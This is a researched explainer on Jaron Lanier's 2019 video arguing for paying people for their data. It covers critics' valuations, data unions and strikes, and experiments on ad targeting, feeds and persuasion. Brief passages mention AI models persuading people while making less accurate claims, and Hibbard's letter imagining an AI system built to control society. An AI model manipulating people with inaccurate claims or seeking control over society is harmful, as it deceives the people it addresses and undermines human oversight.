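# "Jaron Lanier Fixes the Internet": the 2019 New York Times Opinion video and its case for paying people for their data

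## What the video argues

New York Times Opinion published the animated video essay "Jaron Lanier Fixes the Internet" on 23 September 2019. In it, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argues that technology companies should pay people for the data they generate online and that people should join organisations to bargain for that pay.

Lanier is one of the founders of virtual reality, a term he "either coined or popularized", according to the biography that accompanies MIT Media Lab's *MLTalks* (2014). He worked in Atari's research lab in the early 1980s and co-founded VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual-reality goggles. Since *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he has written books criticizing the economics of his own industry while continuing to work in it. The Creative Process, an interview series, lists him as Prime Unifying Scientist in Microsoft's Office of the CTO.

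The video was part of the Privacy Project, which the Times launched on 10 April 2019 to educate readers about online tracking, genetics and facial recognition and to influence the debate over them. The project's Online Journalism Awards entry, *The Privacy Project*, describes phases of education, debate and calls to action, and includes a promise to look critically at the newspaper's own dealings with the data economy.

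Accounts of the video's form differ a little. The payments analyst Tim Sloane, in *Our Industry Should Consider Becoming Advocates for Data Dignity*, describes three parts with elaborate graphics, the third of which answers common objections. In yewknee's *Jaron Lanier Fixes The Internet* (2019), a viewer urged readers the day after the release to watch "all of the videos", and Jaron Lanier's website lists "Data Dignity" as a series with the New York Times. A lecturer on City Tech OpenLab, a college teaching site, called it an interactive piece and assigned it to students who couldn't watch *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that also features Lanier, because they had no Netflix. These accounts are all consistent with a single web page holding three films. The description below relies on such published accounts and quotes Lanier only where they do.

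### From free services to targeted ads

Lanier starts from the fact that most users pay nothing for online services. Xische's *The Bold Idea Behind Data Dignity* (2019), an editorial that sympathises with his proposal without accepting all of it, gives the fullest account of his argument. Around the turn of the century, many people came to believe that knowledge on the internet should be free to share, and music, news and then social media moved to free models. Companies that charged users nothing turned to advertising for income. To earn more from it, they built better and better ways of recording what users did. This led to targeted advertising, which shows each person ads chosen from data about them and people like them, using algorithms that keep changing as more data comes in. On Xische's reading of Lanier, users went along with this without knowing how much data the companies collected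 or what it was worth.

The viewer at yewknee places the emphasis slightly differently, attributing the trouble to a clash between a socialist wish for every service to be free and a capitalist wish for a supply of shiny new products.

getAbstract, a company that condenses books and talks for subscribers, recounts the video's main example in its summary, *Jaron Lanier Fixes the Internet*. Friends from your college post a picture of their new baby, and you like it. Your feed then shows ads for discounted baby slings with your old college's logo on them, and you buy one as a present. The couple receive a gift, the seller makes money, and the technology company earns a commission for enabling the sale, while the summary describes you as "short-changed".

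Lanier objects to the company's commission, even though you found a suitable present at a reduced price and nobody forced you to buy it. To place the ad, the company had to know that you and the couple attended the same university and that they had just had a baby. It earned money from those facts without paying the people who supplied them. By the same reasoning, the couple have a claim too, since their photograph led to the ad and the sale.

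In Digitopoly's *Paying for Data*, the economist Joshua Gans separates two ways a platform uses such data. It aims ads at you, and it improves the algorithms that aim ads at everybody else. In the sling story, the platform first aims the ad by connecting your college with your friends' baby. After the purchase, it has also learned that people in your position buy such things. Merchants and platforms gain from this, and consumers gain if better-matched ads help them, which Gans calls debatable. Gans thinks Lanier objects to how these gains are split, partly out of fairness and partly because a bad split gives everyone the wrong incentives, with too much going to companies that do too little for it.

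The sling example also raises a complaint about manipulation. According to getAbstract's summary, Lanier speaks of a culture of "tricking each other", and your data fuels a "shadow economy". The summary describes the snooping as less sinister than the algorithms that constantly adjust ads to find "the right combination of words and images" to make you click and buy. Paying users does not obviously solve this problem, because a user who received a share of the commission would still see an ad tuned to make them buy. Sloane reports that Lanier expects his scheme to have a moderating effect on social media. The most likely reason is one he gave in a talk the year before, which the last part of this section describes.

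The example also makes the user's contribution look more deliberate than it usually is. Wendy Grossman, a technology columnist, observed in net.wars' *I never paid for it in my life* (2019) that Lanier's examples all involve data that people create actively, by uploading and tagging photos or writing posts. But people produce much of the data the companies trade in without thinking about it, including browsing histories, payment records and mouse movements.

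### Data dignity and the MID

Lanier's remedy begins with a principle he calls data dignity. Sloane quotes the video's definition, under which each person has moral rights, "now and forever", in "every bit of data that exists because you exist". Sloane interprets this as owning the data you generate, but the definition also covers data that other people record about you, such as a hospital's record of your illness.

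Companies would pay people for their data, and services would no longer be free. According to Xische, users would be paid when they post a photo to a social network and when a targeted ad leads to a purchase, so in the sling story you would receive part of what the technology company made from the sale.

Under the proposal, nobody would have to take the money. People who prefer to keep exchanging their data for free use of Instagram could do so, provided they could first see what information the company has collected and how the company uses it.

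Lanier proposes that an intermediary, the mediator of individual data or MID, negotiate for people, since few would want to haggle with Facebook over each photograph. An MID is a membership organisation bigger than an individual and smaller than a nation, which Xische describes as "kind of like a union". It handles requests for its members' data, collects the payments and does the rest of the administration. According to the yewknee post, it would also hold the data. Some MIDs would pay on the spot and others would send a lump sum at the end of the year. Either way, the money could come to resemble a pension, because it would provide a regular income over time.

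MIDs have a minimum size because a large company loses almost nothing when one person withholds data. The maximum size presumably leaves room for several MIDs to compete for members and keeps a government from doing the work.

In the third part of the video, Sloane lists objections: one person's data is worth almost nothing, technology companies will resist, people will not pay for services they now get free, and charging will price poor people out of the internet. Lanier answers the first by saying that Silicon Valley draws trillions of dollars in revenue from private data. He suggests that a small family might receive up to $20,000 a year, a figure that critics immediately disputed.

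The largest gap in the plan is how a MID would come into existence. Gans, on Digitopoly, could not tell whether MIDs would simply emerge or would need a regulatory system to create them, as banks do. If they simply emerged, he asked, wouldn't they just be more technology companies? The policy analyst Will Rinehart (2019), in *How Do You Value Data?*, asked how anyone would write laws to create MIDs. Xische understood Lanier's plan to do without government help and thought this unwise. It suggested that the United Arab Emirates might become a MID, which would break Lanier's rule about size.

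A MID can bargain only if its members can withhold their data, and currently people can hardly use a social network without producing some. Gans finds little on this point in the video and draws on Lanier's other work with Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, to explain that users would need clearer rights to withhold data and cheaper technical means of enforcing those rights.

It is also unclear where one person's data ends. *The Data Isn't Yours (updated)* (DSHR's Blog, 2019) criticizes discussions like Lanier's for blurring "my data" with "data about me". When someone clicks a link or buys something, the customer and the company both know about it, and the record is as much the company's as the customer's. Lanier's definition would award the record to the customer because it would not exist without the customer, but it would not exist without the company either.

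### Earlier versions of the argument

Lanier had been making parts of this case for years. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he argued that treating information as free was dismantling the middle class. In his account, the people who supplied the information received reputation and exposure, while the owners of the biggest computers, which he named Siren Servers, received the money and power. Lanier had once championed free information, but he told Been (2013), in *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments*, that the results had changed his mind.

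The book proposed a very large number of very small payments. Lanier's example in that interview is a translator whose phrases go into an automatic translation program. The translator would receive a small sum whenever the program used those phrases, and over a lifetime the sums would add up to wealth as well as income. The mechanism came from Ted Nelson, a pioneer of information technology, who in the 1960s conceived of a network with two-way links. On such a network, people who supply information can see who is using it and can therefore charge them. Lanier's wording was close to that of the 2019 video when he discussed the same ideas with PBS: "Any information that exists because you exist should bring you rewards."

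The MIDs Lanier proposed in 2019 are much like unions, but his 2013 scheme had none. Payments would go from person to person without a central hub, and he told Been that a middle class would arise through these payments "instead of through unions and other ad hoc mechanisms".

The video opens with a history of the internet taken from Lanier's April 2018 TED talk, *How we need to remake the internet* (Lanier, 2018). In the talk, he described early digital culture as having a passion for making everything free, so that nobody would go without, and a passion for heroic entrepreneurs such as Steve Jobs. He argued that only advertising could satisfy both. Google's earliest ads were harmless, like those a local dentist might place, but as computers became cheaper, algorithms improved and customers got cleverer, the business "turned into behavior modification". Lanier declined to vilify anyone at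 the companies, where he has friends, but called the companies "behavior modification empires".

In that talk, he proposed that users pay for services, and the magazine Cool Hunting reported that he had micropayments or subscriptions in mind. A service that lives on its users' fees doesn't need money from what Lanier called "a third person who wishes to manipulate them". This gives the connection between money and manipulation that the sling example lacks, but it depends on users paying fees. Paying them for their data doesn't remove the third person, who would still be there for anyone who took up the video's offer to keep a free service.

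The idea of the bargaining organisation comes from economics. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), whose co-authors include Lanier and Weyl, contrasts the usual view that data is capital, which companies create by observing willing individuals, with the view that it is work that users contribute and companies should pay for. According to a Spanish summary with the same title (Garcìa Veiga, 2020), if data is capital, the returns go to companies to encourage enterprise, and a basic income supports the workers AI displaces. If data is labor, the returns go to individuals to encourage more and better data, and supplying it becomes a respectable occupation.

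In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a Brookings Institution commentary on the paper, Lanier and Weyl argue that people get no wages for the work of producing data because of monopsony, a market in which one buyer or a very few face many sellers. Suppose 100 people sell their data to a single buyer for $1 each, and the next person will not sell for less than $1.10. If the buyer has to offer everyone the same price, its bill rises from $100 to $111.10, so the extra person's data costs it $11.10. The buyer does better to keep the price at $1 and go without that data. A rival could offer the first 100 people more, but few rivals appear because people join the networks that other people already use.

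Buyers hold down the price of data online, which started at zero. Free services had taught people to trade their data for access, and a company that began paying for some of it would soon face demands to pay for the rest. As Garcìa Veiga reports the argument, an ordinary monopsony depresses wages, but the Siren Servers practically eliminate them, and most users do not even know that what they produce is valuable. A user who holds out alone loses the service, and the company barely notices.

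Zero here refers only to money. Lanier and Weyl describe the present arrangement as an in-kind exchange of services for data, and ask whether it is the best one possible. As evidence of monopsony, they cite their own estimates from data inside Microsoft and colleagues' work in a related setting. Such evidence can show that big buyers have power over the price, but not, by itself, how far the price would rise if they lost that power. A competitive price for one person's data might still be very low. According to Garcìa Veiga's summary, the paper acknowledges that the companies' technology helps to create the data, and that the best share for each side depends on details nobody can yet measure.

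The remedy proposed in the paper is "countervailing power", the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's term for forces that check concentrated capital. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues hoped it would come from some combination of competition, regulation and a data labor movement. Members of a data labor union could strike by withholding their data together, and the union could also certify the quality of the data they supply. The idea of the MID recognisably derives from this union. Lanier and Weyl also wanted regulators to shift ownership of data towards users and consider how a "minimum data wage" would work, so Xische's complaint that Lanier neglects government is fairer as a criticism of the video than of his work as a whole.

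Sloane traces data dignity to "A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society", which Lanier and Weyl published in the Harvard Business Review on 26 September 2018, a year before the video. Lanier has since extended the idea to artificial intelligence.

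## How critics answered it, and what the data is worth

Reviewers liked the video's clarity. getAbstract gave it 10 out of 10 and praised a solution "even a layperson can grasp". Gans enjoyed how accessible it was, though he went on to dispute much of it on Digitopoly. Three years later, the City Tech OpenLab lecturer asked students to explain data dignity and the advertising business model, and to say whether they agreed with Lanier. Most of the criticism concerned money, beginning with the $20,000 figure.

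### The $20,000 household

Rinehart, writing on Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes government intervention in technology, converted Lanier's $20,000 into an hourly wage. Split among a household of four, it is $5,000 each. The research firm eMarketer put social media use at about an hour and a quarter a day, or 456 hours a year. Each person would therefore earn about $10.95 an hour, more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

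In 2018 Facebook took in about $112 per user in the United States and Canada, or $448 for a household of four. Even if it had paid out all of that revenue, the household would have received about 2 percent of Lanier's $20,000 figure. Other companies also make money from the same people's data, but reaching $20,000 would take about 45 companies that each earned as much per person as Facebook.

Published accounts of the video give the figure without a derivation, and related estimates differ widely. In April 2018, Vanek Smith reported on NPR that Weyl thought most people should be getting roughly $1,000 a year, or $4,000 for four people. Lanier may have been thinking of the future, because he and Weyl expected much more in time. Their paper of the same year cited projections that AI might automate as many as half of all jobs in the coming decades, and they thought that pay for data could then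 become "a significant fraction of national income". Progress.org's machine-made summary of *Radical Markets* (2018), Weyl's book with the law professor Eric Posner, does list more than $20,000 a year for a median family of four. However, that sum is the dividend from a proposed tax on property, so it doesn't explain what a family's data would earn.

Today's revenue is a fair test of Lanier's claim only if he meant that companies could pay a family $20,000 now, and in that case the claim fails. Sloane's account suggests that he did mean something like this, since Lanier defends the figure by pointing to the trillions that Silicon Valley already draws from private data. If he was instead forecasting an economy that runs largely on AI, advertising revenue from 2018 can't refute him, but the forecast needs assumptions of its own. Paying $5,000 a year to each of about 330 million Americans would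 cost $1.65 trillion, nearly 8 percent of the US economy in 2019. If the people who supply data received a third of AI revenue, that revenue would have to equal almost a quarter of the economy.

### Four ways to price data

Rinehart describes four ways of valuing data. One of them, the income method, divides a company's revenue, or the price someone paid for the company, by its number of users. When Microsoft bought LinkedIn, for example, reports put the price at $260 per monthly active user. Such figures are averages, so they don't show how much a company would lose if a particular user left.

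To explain why, Rinehart sorts data into three classes. Volunteered data is what people put into a profile or post. Observed data is what the service logs as they use it, and inferred data is what the company works out from the other two. In the video's baby-sling story, the couple's photograph is volunteered, your "like" is observed, and the guess that you would buy a sling is inferred. Rinehart considers inferences the key to the business because they determine which ads and posts people see. But each inference draws on many people's records, so it is hard to say how much any one person contributed to its value. One possible solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each user adds on joining, across every order in which the users might have joined. Nobody could calculate this exactly for a network with billions of users.

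Market prices give the lowest values. Some US states' motor vehicle departments have sold records for as little as one cent each, and advertisers typically pay half a cent for a profile. The College Board, which runs the SAT, sells high-school students' names and approximate scores for 47 cents per student. These prices can understate what data is worth to the company that collected it. When Caesars Entertainment went bankrupt, its customer loyalty program was valued at nearly $1 billion, more than any other asset, but the ombudsman expected it to be hard to sell because another company would struggle to absorb it. Rinehart concludes that data is worth a lot within a relationship and very little outside it, which is why the busy market Lanier wants has not appeared. This also fits Lanier and Weyl's complaint about monopsony, since people whose data is useful mainly to Facebook have nowhere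 else to sell it.

The cost method asks what the data cost to produce, which is difficult to answer when data is a by-product of doing something else.

Finally, shadow prices estimate value from what people give up. Users spend about 20 hours a month on Facebook, which at the average wage of $28 an hour is worth roughly $6,700 a year. That is more than Lanier's $5,000, but it measures how much people value Facebook, not how much Facebook gains from their data. If anything, it supports the reply that users already get a lot in return for their data. Studies of what people would pay for privacy give much smaller figures. In one that Rinehart cites, smartphone users would pay a one-time fee of $2.28 to conceal their browsing history and $4.05 to conceal their contacts.

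The economist Laura Veldkamp has since proposed a way to get a better estimate of what data is worth. In *The Hidden Price of Data*, Veldkamp (2025) counts five valuation methods and considers none of them infallible. Veldkamp argues that people already receive payment for their data whenever they buy something, because companies that want data lower their prices to encourage more transactions. But customers can't see how large that discount is. Veldkamp would make companies post two prices, one for customers who let the company use the data from the transaction and one for customers who don't. The difference would be the price of the data. For a free social network, the second price would amount to a subscription, much like the one Lanier proposed in his 2018 TED talk.

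### Who would end up paying

Gans, writing on Digitopoly, treats a platform's two uses of your data as separate pricing problems. If the merchant funds the payment you receive for data used to target ads at you, that payment becomes one of the merchant's costs, and you may pay for it through a higher price on whatever the ad sells, such as a baby sling.

Gans worked through this problem a year before the video, in Digitopoly's *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense* (2018). He imagines a monopoly that charges for its service. Suppose the service is worth $10 a month to you and supplying your data costs you $2 in inconvenience and lost privacy. You will pay at most $8, so the company charges that. Now the government requires it to pay you $3 for your data. You will now pay up to $11, so the company charges $11, hands back $3 and keeps $8 as before. In Gans's notation,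 *v*(*x*) is the value of the service when you supply an amount of data *x*, *c* is your cost per unit of data and *t* is the required payment per unit. The company charges *v*(*x*) − *cx* + *tx* and pays you *tx*, so its profit is *v*(*x*) − *cx*, whatever the payment.

The result changes if you can choose how much data to supply. You will supply more than you otherwise would, because the payment makes up for some of the privacy you lose. The company's profit falls, you still gain nothing, and some of the data is worth less than the privacy lost in supplying it.

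Free services funded by ads are different, because the company has no price to raise. Gans finds that a required payment for data works like a minimum wage in this case. It can leave users better off, but the company will use less data, and people who liked what the company did with their data may be worse off. Advertisers also get part of the money they spend from profits on sales to those same users.

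This matters for Lanier's plan because the video proposes that people pay for services as well as receive money for their data, and in that case a higher price can cancel out the payment. Gans's result depends, though, on a monopoly that can charge each user the most they would pay. A MID is meant to stop companies from making such take-it-or-leave-it offers. Its members would gain if it could hold down the fee as well as raise the payment, but bargaining over the payment alone might achieve nothing.

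### Why one person's data is cheap

The second use of data, training algorithms, raises a different problem, which is that one more shopper's data adds little to an algorithm that has already learned from millions. Digitopoly says that you may be unique as a data point, but the purpose of a statistical pool is to make you non-unique.

Lanier and Weyl had anticipated this objection in 2018. They accept that extra data soon loses its value if you are estimating a fixed set of quantities. But more data also lets machine learning handle harder tasks, some of which can't be attempted without a great deal of it. If the harder tasks are also worth much more, the returns to data might fall slowly or even rise. This is a reasonable argument for the value of a large body of data, but a weaker argument for the value of any one person's data, because the company still wouldn't notice if it were missing.

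Gans also pointed to a new economics paper, *Too Much Data* by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and others, that gives another reason for low prices. Your data reveals things about people like you. If your friends, neighbours and colleagues have all shared theirs, a platform can guess most of what it wants to know about you. You then have little privacy left to protect, so you will sell your own data cheaply.

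Their simplest example has two users whose characteristics are almost perfectly correlated. Information about each user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at 1/2, and the second values hers at *v*, which may be very high. The first user is willing to sell because the platform can offer her more than 1/2. From her data, the platform can infer almost everything about the second user, who might as well sell for nearly nothing. But once the second user sells, her data exposes the first user too, who then also has to accept nearly nothing. The platform gets both users' data for almost no money, even if the second user cared a great deal about privacy.

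In the full model, the platform has to compensate you only for the extra information your own data gives away. If other people's data has already revealed 95 percent of what it could learn about you, and you value keeping all of it private at $100, you will accept $5. A low price is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy, though commentators often read the small sums in the experiments above that way. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, and that under some conditions shutting down data markets would improve welfare.

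A union could help by bargaining for both users in the example and refusing to sell either person's data for less than 1/2 + *v*, the full value of the privacy that both would lose. But it would have to represent nearly everyone whose data reveals something about its members. This is a problem for Lanier's proposal, which doesn't allow any MID to be as big as a nation. A platform could buy data from the cheapest MID and use it to make guesses about the members of the others.

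*Too Much Data* also proposes an intermediary, but its purpose is to stop harmful sales, and the paper doesn't claim that anyone would earn $20,000. The intermediary would transform each person's data to remove whatever is informative about other people before passing it on, which would protect the second user from the first user's decision to sell.

### Can a union bargain over shared records?

David Rosenthal, who argued on DSHR's Blog that the user and the company share the record of a click, also thinks Lanier exaggerates what the user's copy is worth. The company can combine its copy with millions of others to make something people will pay for, but the user can't. Rosenthal gives the example of a political advertiser, who wants to reach a set of people with particular attributes and has no interest in any one individual.

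Collective bargaining answers part of this. A MID with millions of members would have its own aggregate data and could offer the advertiser the people the advertiser wanted. But the company would still have its own record of every interaction on its site, and the MID couldn't withhold those records unless the law gave its members a say over how the company used them. Without such a law, members could only stop producing new records, which would usually mean staying off the service.

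Posner and Weyl think this could still be powerful. A union might ask its members to stay off Facebook for a day, or have them reach Facebook through the union's own platform, which could cut off access during a strike. Facebook would lose advertising revenue as well as data, as if striking car workers could also stop buying cars. People join social networks because their friends are there, so they would be embarrassed to break a strike their friends had joined. Weyl told ProMarket that the most compelling feature of a data union was how automatic a strike could be, since software could interrupt the connection.

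Posner and Weyl admit that the technical details would be complex and that unions might abuse their authority. Levine (2020), in *Radical Markets by Eric Posner and E. Glen Weyl*, found most of the book's proposals too poorly thought out to be "a serious plan of action".

According to an AI-written entry on progress.org's wiki, Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated data strikes in 2019 using data from a real recommender system, software that suggests things a user may like. When about 30 percent of users withheld their data, the system lost roughly half of what it had gained from personalization. But strikes became less effective as the dataset grew, and the companies Lanier most wants to challenge have the largest datasets. Companies can also keep using what they learned before a strike. *Data Leverage* (2020) therefore argues that the success of strikes depends on how well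 regulation can force companies to retrain or delete their models, so that withdrawn data stops influencing them. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) likewise suggests that policy may have to support trusted intermediaries that represent producers of information.

Even a strong union would have to agree on a price. Gans compares the problem to music royalties, a field where he had recently taken part in a rate dispute. Music has clear property rights, collecting agencies and a regulatory structure, yet economists still periodically argue about the right price and even how to structure it. Data has much less of this legal and institutional support. Gans dismissed the prospect of $20,000 a year for each household with "tell 'em they're dreaming", because people can write music and not earn that much.

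### Incentives and rights

Several critics thought that large payments would do harm. In her net.wars column, Grossman argued that being paid to post on Facebook would make people upload more data indiscriminately, when they should think more carefully about privacy. Payment would also turn hobbies into jobs, and payment intermediaries would keep records that law enforcement could also demand.

The designer Kasey Klimes had raised a related worry a month before the video, in *A (Constructive) Critique of Data as Labor*. Klimes expected people to flood the network with worthless data unless someone could measure its quality in a way that was hard to game. It is unclear how anyone would do that for a restaurant review. Klimes also pointed out that rich people's shopping preferences are worth more to sellers than poor people's, so paying market rates for data could widen the inequality Lanier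 wants to reduce.

Lanier thinks payment would improve quality. In *Data Dignity* (2020), Lanier and Balwit blame the advertising model for the poor quality of what is online now, and argue that paid users would be "aware, able, and motivated" to improve it. In the 2018 paper, the data union certifies the quality of its members' data, which at least partly answers Klimes. Certification works best for deliberate contributions such as translations, and it is hard to see what a union would certify about data such as mouse movements.

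Grossman also objects that people can't know what they are selling. Net.wars separates data you choose to give, such as a post, from data you have no choice about, such as the passport details an airline requires. You can revise or take back a post, but you don't know what your unconscious mouse movements reveal and can't edit them. Even deliberate posts can have uses nobody foresaw. In Flickr's early years, parents posted photographs of their children there. They didn't expect that Yahoo, its later owner, would offer researchers a database of Flickr photographs in 2014 for training AI, or that systems trained on them would help to track protesters. A MID could employ experts to judge the likely uses of data and negotiate limits on them, but they couldn't have predicted these uses either.

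Grossman sees this as a reason not to treat data as a commodity at all. She sees a growing consensus outside the United States that data protection is a fundamental right, and she compares selling data to selling a kidney, which is illegal even in the US. Treating data as labor offers a reply, because the law lets people sell their work, though not themselves, and limits what an employer can ask of them. Lanier and Weyl also welcome Europe's data protection law as a step towards users' ownership of their data. But an employee can quit and take their future work elsewhere, while data can remain in use long after the person who supplied it has changed their mind. The comparison with labor would be much stronger if people could withdraw data they had already sold.

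Bill Hibbard, who has written about the dangers of AI, sent the Times a letter two days after the video appeared. In *We Should Be Paid To Not Interact With the Internet*, Hibbard (2019) grants that payment sounds like a good way to spread the wealth from technology. He asks readers to imagine a large AI system designed to control human society. It would need a predictive model of society, and would have to interact with people as much as possible to learn one. Paying people for their data would increase those interactions, especially among people who had lost their jobs to AI. Hibbard suggests that it may be better to pay people to stay offline, and says the real need is for companies to disclose how their AI systems work and what they are used for.

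The letter gives no evidence that anyone is building such a system, but it describes the incentive correctly. Lanier and Weyl present data work as a source of income and meaning for people whose occupations have disappeared, and they want it to produce more and better data. A union could refuse to supply data to a project its members thought dangerous, but they would lose income by refusing, and those who had lost their jobs to AI could least afford that.

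## Experiments on whether ads and feeds steer people

The video's complaint about manipulation conflates three things a company might do to a user: sell them a product, hold their attention, or change what they believe. A company can do one without doing the others. An ad can sell a baby sling without changing the buyer's politics, and a feed can keep people scrolling without persuading them of anything. Researchers have tested whether personal data makes ads sell more, whether feed algorithms change what people feel or believe, and whether messages tailored to the individual persuade better than general ones.

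### Selling a product

The evidence is strongest for getting people to buy things. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) experimented on 70,909 Facebook and Instagram ad campaigns during one week in autumn 2021. They wanted to know what advertisers gain from off-site data, information about what people do outside the two platforms. For instance, a shoe shop can put a few lines of code on its website that report each purchase to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta uses these reports to predict who else is likely to buy, and shows the shop's ads to those people.

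The researchers took two slices of each campaign, each with 5 percent of the audience and 5 percent of the budget. In one slice, Meta used the purchase reports to aim the ads at likely buyers, as usual. In the other, it aimed them at people likely to click on the ad, since it can observe clicks on its own platforms without the reports. A random tenth of the users in each slice never received the ad, so the researchers could subtract the people who would have bought anyway. Winning one extra customer cost a typical campaign $38.16 when Meta aimed for purchases and $49.93, or 31 percent more, when it aimed for clicks.

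Personal data still helped win those 20 customers. The click-seeking ads used everything Meta knew from its own platforms, and some of its predictions probably also reflected earlier purchase reports, so removing all off-site data would probably cost advertisers more. The experiment also estimates only what one advertiser would lose by switching alone. If every advertiser lost the data at once, ad prices would change too. Two of the four authors worked at Meta during the research. Meta could review the paper for confidential information but couldn't restrict its publication over its findings.

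It is less clear that these ads manipulated anyone. The system that Wernerfelt and colleagues describe mostly searches for people who are likely to buy, which is different from persuading reluctant people to buy. When the researchers looked at purchases six months later, the ads aimed at buyers had also produced more long-term customers per dollar. The data may have matched people with products that suited them, or advertisers may have kept showing the same people more ads, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

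### Holding attention and changing beliefs

Meta and outside academics ran the best-known experiments on feeds, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, so the algorithm was clearly good at holding attention. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content. But over three months their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not measurably change.

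*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 people that kept the algorithm but made it show fewer posts from sources that shared a user's political leaning. Those posts fell from 54 percent of what users saw to 36 percent, but none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th.

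Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues did not account for these changes in their chronological-feed experiment. The ordinary algorithm might have compared less favorably with a chronological feed than the emergency version did.

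A bigger problem is that most participants had already used the algorithm for years. If it had changed their views, a few months without it might not change them back. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this on X, formerly Twitter, by randomly assigning 4,965 US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes, just as it had none on Facebook.

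Switching on X's algorithmic feed did have an effect. Among roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Across all the questions about policy and current events, opinion shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is about the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook, so the two results are closer than "an effect" and "no effect" suggest. As on Facebook, party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change.

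Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed posts from political activists 27 percent more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58 percent less often. New users of the algorithm began following conservative activists, and would keep seeing their posts even if they later turned the algorithm off. This explanation is plausible, but people who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from those who don't.

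Other researchers have changed the algorithm's choices instead of switching it off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for a week (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 100, users who saw fewer of these posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, while those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also rose and fell with the posts by about four to five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the follow-up survey found no lasting change in either emotion.

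The largest test of this kind ran for six months around the 2024 election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, such as feeds that promoted constructive posts or added reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a feeling thermometer. That is a small effect, although the gap has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

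These experiments also show that a feed can become less divisive without losing its audience. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X. In the longer experiment, the alternative feeds reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the feeds that added news or challenged political stereotypes.

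Attention is also a poor guide to what users want. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that researchers found X's algorithm favours posts at odds with users' stated values. The researchers suggest this happens because people reply to posts they dislike, and the algorithm responds to angry replies by showing more such posts. This supports Lanier better than the polarization results do, because the algorithm succeeds at getting engagement while showing people posts they would not have chosen.

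### Fitting the message to the person

getAbstract's account of the video describes ads that are constantly tuned. If this tuning is powerful, a message written for you should persuade you much better than one written for everybody.

The largest test found that personalisation made only a small difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models, most of which tried to change their minds. Some models were given the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some had also been trained with details such as age and party. This personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling a model to give plenty of facts and evidence raised the average shift much more,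 from 8.3 points to 10.6. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Smaller studies disagree about whether personalising a message makes it more persuasive. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), parents read AI-written letters about climate change from either an unnamed future person or their own future child. Neither version increased support for climate policies or willingness to donate significantly more than a factual report did. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of its two studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong type of person consistently did worse than generic ones. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites four studies in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles did better than messages without personalisation.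 A more recent review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) finds the same disagreement.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models a few facts about each person, whereas a platform may have years of records and can try out many versions of an ad on millions of people. Richer data could therefore make tailoring more effective than it was in their experiment. The newest models they tested also date from the first half of 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven later systems and found that they shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign ads. But that doesn't show that personal data caused the larger shift, and the British results suggest that AI can achieve most of its persuasive effect without such data.

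### Effects on a whole society

All of these experiments change what a few people see but not what the people around them see. They can measure the effect on those few, but they miss any effect that works through other people. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking what kinds of posts will spread, and change what they write as a result. An experiment on individual readers can't detect this, because the treatment and control groups both choose from posts that the algorithm has already influenced.

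Munger, who writes the social-science newsletter *Never Met a Science*, thinks the largest effect of social media by far is the audience's influence on the people who post. He is more sceptical that algorithms have power over readers, and notes that platforms benefit when advertisers believe they do.

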